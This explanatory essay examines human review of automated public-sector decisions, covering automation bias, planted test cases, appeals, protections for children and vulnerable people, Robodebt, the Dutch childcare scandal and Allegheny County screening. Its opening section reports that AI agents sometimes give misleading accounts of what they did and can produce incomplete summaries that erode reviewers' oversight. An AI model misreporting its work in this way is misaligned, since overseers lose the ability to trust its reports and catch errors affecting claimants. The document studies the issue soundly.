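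Agents make several of these problems worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. A scoring model gives a reviewer one number to question, whereas an agent may take many steps, faster than anyone can follow, before it proposes anything. People also get so many approval requests from agents that they stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue.

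Reviewers then look for shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is sound because it passed automated tests. An official might similarly read an agent's summary of a claim instead of the file. If the agent left out the claimant's letter about back pay, the summary would still look complete. Agents also sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

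Over time, reviewers may lose the skill to do the work themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. New staff may never acquire the skill, and an official who has only approved an agent's income calculations may not recognize a wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on people's responses, so careless approvals could teach later models to repeat the mistakes.

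The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from programmers, students and pilots, and some of it is preliminary. Officials who review claims may behave differently, because they handle many similar cases and can learn what typical mistakes look like. But the argument about volume seems likely to apply to them too. If an agent takes 60 steps on each claim and an official has five minutes to review it, the official has five seconds per step.

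Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and to design screens that help people understand a task again after losing track of it. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and give them regular practice working without the agent. For decisions about people, an obvious place for a pause is just before an agent sends a refusal.

### Deciding before seeing the score

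An official who decides before seeing the software's answer cannot simply adopt it. The EDPS gives the example of radiology, where some clinicians make an initial judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. It says that this can reduce automation bias but does not say by how much.

The Wisconsin trial offers some indirect support. The judge made about as many errors with the score as without it, so hiding the score would not have reduced accuracy. Hiding a better tool's score might, since people in the experiments usually did better with AI than alone.

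The main drawback is that an official who assesses every claim from the beginning saves no time, which is often what the office bought the software to do. The office could instead hide the score in a random sample of cases and compare the results with the rest. If officials reverse 20 per cent of refusals when they decide first but only 3 per cent when they see the score first, they are either deferring to the score or using it to avoid mistakes. Checking some of the disputed cases would show which explanation is right.

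### Planted test cases

Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon, so their attention can drift. Some airports use software that adds fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they found each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the technique for other kinds of oversight, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks EU institutions whether they regularly plant anomalies and record how accurately and quickly staff respond.

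A benefits office could add invented claims with known answers to the review queue. These should include correct refusals as well as wrong ones, because otherwise an official who reversed every refusal would get a perfect score. The office could use the results to estimate *w* and *r*, the two shares that determine whether review does more good than harm.

The office would need many invented claims, because an official who catches 2 of 20 wrong refusals could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent. Planted cases are therefore better for assessing a whole team than for ranking individuals. They also work better when there is a clear right answer, such as whether a suitcase contains a gun, than when there may not be one, such as whether two people live together as a couple. Staff may also learn to recognise the invented claimants.

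### Monitoring overrides

The EDPS checklist also asks whether an institution records and analyses every override, and whether it audits a sample of decisions (for example, 10 per cent) that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of whether human review improves decisions. The official in the first example reversed 60 of 1,000 flags, but only 20 of those 60 flags were wrong. A much better official might also reverse 60 flags, of which 50 were wrong. To tell the two officials apart, someone has to establish the correct answer in a sample of cases, including some that the official left unchanged.

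An office that did this could learn from its best reviewers. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant information that the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail, but they did not test such training. The office could also let only its stronger reviewers overrule the software, but it would need enough cases to identify them reliably, and judges would probably see that restriction as a threat to their independence.

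Monitoring reviewers can backfire if they feel that management is looking for someone to blame. The EDPS wants organisations to investigate why the whole process failed instead of making the reviewer a scapegoat. Auditing reviewers' agreements with the system as often as their reversals would also help, because neither choice would then be easier for them.

### More reviewers, better explanations or separate tasks

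The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, but this adds little if both reviewers are weak. Suppose two officials like the one in the first example review the 1,000 flags independently, and either can reverse a flag. They would clear 38 honest claimants and let 78 fraudulent claims through, which raises the number of errors to 240 but lowers their cost to 564. If both had to agree on a reversal, they would clear only 2 honest claimants. In practice, two colleagues with the same training and information would tend to make the same mistakes, so a second reviewer would add even less.

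Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians, whose treatment choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. An explanation that points to evidence, such as the payslip behind an income figure, is probably more useful to a reviewer than one that only sounds reasonable.

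The EDPS report says effective oversight requires reviewers to have a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use their power, and intentions that fit the role. Its checklist adds practical measures, such as a maximum workload per shift and the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. These conditions and measures match the causes of weak review well, but the EDPS does not cite a trial of them all together. It also warns that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly.

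Human review has a fairly narrow role. It improves decisions most when the software is bad, but an organisation should not be using bad software. If the software is very good, an average reviewer may make its decisions worse. Review is most useful when the software falls between these extremes, or when the reviewer has information the software lacks and knows how to use it.

Dividing the work between people and AI may therefore be better than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this does not prove the division caused the improvement, and only three experiments in their 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance. Still, dividing the work suits many benefits decisions. Software could add up a tenant's income, while an official decides whether an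 unusual payment should count instead of checking a decision the software has already made.

### Review beforehand and appeal afterwards

Review before a decision takes effect covers everyone, while an appeal covers only people who ask for one. However, people who appeal usually bring evidence that the first decision-maker did not have.

Suppose the office drops prior review and stops payments on all 1,000 flagged claims. Fifty of the 200 honest claimants and 40 of the 800 fraudulent ones appeal. On appeal, officials see the claimants' evidence and reverse 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 10 per cent of the right ones. The table compares the results, again counting a wrong flag as three times as bad as a missed one.

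| | Cases reviewed | Honest claimants cleared | Fraudulent claims let through | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Prior review | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 580 |
| Appeal | 90 | 30 | 4 | 514 |

On these numbers, appeals achieve more with less than a tenth of the work, although each appeal would take longer than a prior review. But prior review could be more effective. If officials reversed 21 per cent of the wrong flags beforehand instead of 10, the cost of errors would be 514, the same as with appeals. The table also leaves out the harm that honest claimants suffer while they wait for an appeal.

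Appeals also correct mistakes unevenly because, as Green observes, many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for human intervention. Suppose 100 of the 200 honest claimants are confident with official letters, and 40 of them appeal, but only 10 of the other 100 do. At the same 60 per cent success rate, 24 of the confident claimants and 6 of the others get their money back, a fourfold difference even though the officials treated every appellant alike.

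The same imbalance can mislead the office about its software. The EDPS checklist encourages organisations to use feedback from affected people when they update a system. If most of the feedback comes from confident claimants, the office will mostly fix the mistakes that affect them. Reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed would show mistakes that had not come up in appeals, and the office could then reopen similar cases.

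An office can combine the main advantages of both by contacting the claimant before it decides. It could say which payment put the income over the limit, ask whether there is an explanation, and have an official read the reply. The official would then have independent information, and the claimant would not have to start a formal appeal. Some people would still not reply. The office should not treat their silence as an admission, and an official could telephone them or look for the missing evidence elsewhere.

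Human review before the change takes effect suits decisions to stop a benefit, as long as the office keeps paying during the review. If the office can follow an automated refusal with a human decision within days, a new claimant may be better off with a quick refusal that identifies the problem than with three weeks in a queue.

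## Children, claimants and other vulnerable people

A tenant who is wrongly refused housing benefit can usually get by with six months' savings, but one with no savings may lose their home and may also find it harder to appeal. Some laws give vulnerable people extra protection from automated decisions. A stricter policy would ban fully automated decisions about them, but whether that would help depends partly on who counts as vulnerable.

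### Two meanings of vulnerability

People are traditionally considered vulnerable if they belong to a listed group, such as children, asylum seekers or people with disabilities. Vulnerability can also mean a situation that anyone may enter or leave, such as depending on one office for income or going through a crisis. *Vulnerable data subjects* (Malgieri and Niklas, 2020) describes a long dispute between these two views. Critics of the first say that lists stigmatise the people on them, while critics of the second say that calling everyone vulnerable hides the injustices that particular groups suffer.

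In 2009, the bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed a compromise in which everyone can be vulnerable, but some people have more layers of vulnerability than others, depending on their circumstances. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* cites her example of a woman who is not inherently vulnerable but becomes so in a country that limits women's reproductive rights. If she is also poor and illiterate, she is more vulnerable than a wealthy, educated woman in the same country.

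Suppose a self-employed builder has a stroke, loses their income, struggles to read long letters and depends on a benefits office. Luna would call the stroke a layer of vulnerability with a cascading effect, because it causes the other layers. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains that a layer may do no harm until something triggers it. The office might trigger harm by writing to the builder that their benefit will stop unless they reply within 14 days. It could remove that danger by telephoning, even though it cannot undo the stroke.

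EU data protection regulators list children, employees, patients, asylum seekers and older people as examples of vulnerable people, but also include anyone whose relationship with an organisation involves an imbalance of power. That description fits almost every benefits claimant and most job applicants. A rule that used this broad definition would therefore cover most of the decisions that laws on automation already restrict. Malgieri and Niklas prefer to match the level of protection to the risk each person faces, which is fairer than a list but much harder to apply to thousands of claims.

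### Rules for children

Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention children, but under Recital 71, in the preamble, a solely automated decision with significant effects "should not concern a child". In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a preamble has "no binding legal force". Nobody can rely on one to depart from a law's actual provisions, or to interpret them in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

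Recital 71 therefore cannot add a ban on decisions about children that Article 22 does not contain. It can still guide interpretation where the article's wording is open, for example when a court decides whether automation is "necessary" for a contract with a 16-year-old. EU regulators advise organisations generally not to rely on Article 22's exceptions for children, but accept that automation may sometimes be necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare.

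The UK's new provisions do not mention children either. Earlier guidance from the ICO cited the recital and concluded that automated decisions about children should not be the norm. In its current guidance, *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions*, the ICO does not cite the recital but tells organisations to avoid such decisions wherever possible. An organisation that goes ahead must first assess the risks. It must also adapt its safeguards to children's needs, because a young child who cannot understand a decision letter can make little use of a right to contest the decision.

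The ICO gives examples of automated decisions that affect children. If a council's software decides whether a child qualifies for free school meals, the decision has a legal effect. If a video service automatically removes a 16-year-old's video, the effect can be significant because the teenager earns money from videos. In a third example, an online game profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. The ICO considers this likely to be a significant effect because the game manipulates their behaviour, even though no one has refused them anything.

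### Rules for sensitive data and manipulation

Article 22(4) of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. One of the ordinary exceptions must apply, and the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. *Humans in the lead* (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026) notes that the UK kept a similar restriction when it relaxed its other limits. Under the UK's Article 22B, the restriction applies even if a decision relies only partly on sensitive data.

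These rules apply according to the type of data used, so they do not always protect vulnerable people. A claim for disability benefit will normally involve health data. A homeless 17-year-old's claim for housing support may involve only age, income and last address, none of which is legally sensitive. The teenager may therefore not get the stricter protection that a wealthy adult gets when reporting high blood pressure to a travel insurer.

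Explicit consent is a weak safeguard for a child. In a House of Lords debate in January 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025), Baroness Kidron proposed that children should be unable to consent to the use of sensitive data in automated decisions. She argued that "there are some things that children should not be able to consent to", but was not sure her amendment was the right answer. The minister treated it as a proposal about law enforcement agencies. For other organisations, Article 22B sets no minimum age for explicit consent.

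The EU's AI Act treats vulnerability mainly as something an AI system might exploit. Article 5 bans AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a system that pressures people in debt into taking ruinous loans, but not one that refuses them a loan. Article 9 also requires developers of high-risk systems to consider whether their product is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Neither article requires a human to make the decisions about vulnerable people.

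Some public bodies go further by policy. When the UK Home Office tested two AI tools for asylum caseworkers, it left the decisions to the caseworkers. Its 2025 evaluation found that a tool for summarising interviews saved them 23 minutes per case. But 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, so the Home Office removed those summaries from the trial. A policy against automated decisions would not by itself prevent a caseworker from wrongly refusing someone asylum after relying on a bad summary.

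### The argument for excluding vulnerable people

The general arguments for a human decision apply to everyone. The argument for excluding vulnerable people adds four claims about their position:

1. They lose more than others when a decision is wrong.
2. They are less able to contest it.
3. Data represent them poorly, so software makes more mistakes about them.
4. They often cannot refuse to deal with the organisation or its software.
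5. So no organisation should make fully automated decisions about them.

People without money or support usually lose more from an adverse decision, but this is less reliably true of groups listed as vulnerable. A pensioner with a large income may suffer less from a refused loan than a young worker who needs a car to keep a job. Greater loss is a reason to take more care before an adverse decision, but not to delay a favourable one.

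The second premise is plausible, given how many people never ask for human intervention. But an office could help them by reviewing every refusal, whether or not the claimant asks, or by paying for an adviser. Excluding claimants from automation would not help people who cannot challenge a wrongful refusal by an official, but these measures would.

How much data a model has about vulnerable people depends on the system. Suppose a model learns from 50,000 past claims, 2 per cent of which came from people who needed an interpreter. That is 1,000 claims, and if 5 per cent of them involved fraud, the model has only 50 examples of fraud from that group. It may well perform worse for them. But poor families often have the opposite problem, which more data would not fix. They use public services more, so an agency holds years of records about their debts, addresses and contacts with officials, while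 a richer family with similar problems has paid for private help, so the agency has few records about it.

The fourth premise is the strongest. Claimants cannot choose another benefits office, and children cannot choose another child welfare agency, so their consent to automation means little. But they cannot refuse an official's decision either, so the premise favours neither officials nor automated systems.

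Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if officials would also treat these people better than the software does. An office has to test this, because the answer may differ between groups and kinds of decision.

### What exclusion could cost

Delay is the most serious drawback of exempting vulnerable people from automated decisions. Someone without savings may be unable to wait three weeks for an official's decision, even if it is slightly more accurate. If the exempt group is large, its members also compete for officials' time.

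Officials may also be biased against the people the exclusion is meant to protect. In the New York bail research, judges' decisions accounted for most of the racial gap in release rates. Moving a group's cases from software to officials helps only if the officials are fairer, which an office cannot know if it has never measured how fair their decisions are.

The office must also identify vulnerable people before it can exempt them. To exempt everyone with a mental illness, it would have to ask people about their health or infer the illness from other records, which means collecting or creating sensitive data. A person fleeing an abusive partner may have good reasons not to say so on a form. Records of who is vulnerable may also be out of date within months.

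Suppose 1,000 of an office's 10,000 claimants are in crisis. If its screening identifies 60 per cent of them and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others, it exempts 600 people in crisis and 450 who are not, and misses 400. The people it misses may be the most isolated. It would be safer to base the protection on the type of decision, such as stopping someone's only income, so that nobody has to prove they are vulnerable.

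Excluding vulnerable people can also deny them a better service. Once medical researchers classify a stigmatised population as vulnerable, the default way to protect it is often to exclude it from studies, according to *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research*. *Shared decision making in mental health* adds that this leaves little knowledge about the people it was meant to protect. The same could happen with automated decisions, because developers who never test a system on disabled claimants will not learn how to make it work for them.

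A council could use benefit records to award free school meals to every eligible child without an application. A strict ban on automated decisions about children would prevent this, and some children would go without because their parents had not filled in a form.

### A machine that may grant but not refuse

A narrower rule would let software approve a request but require a person to make any refusal. Canada's study permit model and California's law on health insurers already work roughly this way. The EU adopted a similar design in 2018 for ETIAS, its travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. The system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks against databases and screening rules find nothing. Otherwise, staff examine the case, and only a national authority can refuse authorisation.

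Automated decisions may greatly help people who cannot wait. Suppose 1,000 eligible people claim a benefit. Software would decide in one day and wrongly refuse 6 per cent of them, while officials would take 21 days and wrongly refuse 4 per cent. An appeal would correct a wrong refusal after another 30 days. A third option is for software to approve the 800 clearest claims and officials to decide the other 200, still taking 21 days and wrongly refusing 4 per cent of those they decide.

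| Who decides | Wrong refusals | Average wait if all of them appeal | People never paid if half do not appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 60 | 2.8 days | 30 |
| Officials alone | 40 | 22.2 days | 20 |
| Software approves, officials decide the rest | 8 | 5.2 days | 4 |

The last row is probably too favourable, because the 200 remaining claims would be harder than average. If officials wrongly refused 10 per cent of them, there would be 20 wrong refusals, which is still half as many as when officials decide every claim.

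Many of the people left in the slower queue will be vulnerable, so an office should publish waiting times for that queue separately. Officials may also start to treat any case the software did not approve as suspicious, so the office should tell them when the software simply lacked enough information.

A wrong approval can also hurt the claimant. If the software pays someone who was not entitled, the office may demand the money back a year later, after the person has spent it on food and rent. The rule would need to treat a demand for repayment as an adverse decision that only a human can make. A fairer version would also stop the office from recovering money it paid because of its own mistake.

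Some decisions have no clearly favourable outcome. When a child welfare agency decides not to investigate a report of abuse, the parents may be relieved, but the child may remain in danger. Both are vulnerable, and a rule that lets software close cases but not open them would protect the parents while putting the child at risk.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in several versions from 2015 to 2020, was used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Software compared the income claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, the software could divide the annual figure equally among the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the averages.

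Averaging a person's annual income across fortnights can create a false debt if their earnings vary during the year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and correctly claims benefit for the other 13. Averaging treats the student as earning A$500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, which adds up to a false debt of A$2,275.

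Previously, when records disagreed, officials could ask an employer for payslips before claiming that someone owed money. Robodebt largely removed this step and left claimants to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Without payslips, staff who checked the notices had little to compare the income averages with.

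In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each.

The scheme's policy of treating average income as proof of actual income was unlawful. An official applying the policy by hand would have produced the same false debts, and so would better software. Automation made it easy to apply the policy to hundreds of thousands of people before a court had ruled on it. Human review of each debt would have helped only if the reviewer had the evidence, time and authority to reject an average.

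The scheme also supports the second premise of the argument for exclusion, because someone who had moved house, lost their records or become ill was less able to disprove a debt. But exempting listed groups would have left the student in the example with a false debt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that officials received no information about why the model had flagged a case.

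DWP's officials cannot tell flagged requests from unflagged ones, but the Dutch officials knew when a case had been flagged as suspicious, though not why. They had a reason to look for something wrong but no specific suspicion to test, so an honest mistake on a form could seem to confirm the flag.

For years the Dutch tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs might have to repay the whole allowance, which could ruin them financially. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might owe all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation of the law until October 2019. An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 victims. The cabinet resigned over the scandal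 in January 2021.

The repayment rule did not come from the model, though the scandal is sometimes told as a story about an algorithm. Staff also selected some of the victims themselves, by investigating entire childcare agencies and the parents who used them. If the authority had deleted the model but kept the rule, an official who found a missing receipt could still have bankrupted a family. Under a milder rule, a wrong flag would have led to a modest correction.

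The Dutch tax authority's model contributed one distinct harm by directing more suspicion at people without Dutch nationality. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Human review did not remove this bias because each official saw a single file, and finding out whether the tax authority was investigating foreign parents more often than Dutch ones required comparing the groups.

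A rule against fully automated decisions might not have applied, because officials reviewed the flagged cases. That would have depended on whether the officials' involvement was meaningful, and parents who did not know that a model had flagged them could hardly have raised the question.

### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the staff member who takes the call decides whether to open an investigation. The tool searches public records about the family and gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to open one.

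For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show staff some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop in the Presence of Erroneous Algorithmic Scores*, compared those scores with the correct ones. Staff's decisions changed after the tool was introduced, which suggests they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

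This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the staff were making real decisions and did not know about the fault. They also had information the tool lacked, including what the caller had just told them. For example, a high score might make little sense if the caller was worried about a child's torn coat. Staff did not catch every error, and the researchers could not randomize which scores were wrong, so the result is not a reliable estimate of the share of errors that staff in other offices would catch.

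Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions and interviewed staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reported children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. Staff said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations.

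A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and the researchers' results on accuracy were mixed. Accuracy is also hard to define here because the tool predicts removal from home, which is itself a decision by the authorities. If they have removed Black children too readily in the past, a model can predict removals well and still be poor at identifying which children are in danger.

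Of the three cases, Allegheny best supports keeping a person in the loop. The staff had separate evidence, a specific question and some freedom to disagree. But the county had chosen to predict removal and to use records that contain more about poor families, and no screener could change those policies during a call.

### The UK committee's proposals

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law and regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that the risks are particularly acute for already marginalised groups, including Black and minority ethnic people. The committee heard evidence about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect these groups, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

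The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. The Dutch scandal is good evidence for that view. The committee wants obligations to rise with the risk a system poses, and did not propose a general exclusion for vulnerable people. This approach is closer to Luna's layers than to a list of vulnerable groups.

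Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, describes proposals that would require organisations to disclose when they use AI that can significantly affect people, and to explain what they use it for. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Disclosure would have helped the Dutch parents to ask why the authority had singled them out. Prior approval seems more useful for people who are unlikely to complain, because it does not depend on them to find the fault.

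The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

A new law's reach would also depend heavily on how it defined AI. The committee describes AI systems broadly as machines that perceive, learn and act. Robodebt's central calculation divided a year's income by 26, which involves no learning. A law limited to AI in that sense could miss Robodebt, the largest of the three cases, whereas Canada's directive also covers simple rule-based software.
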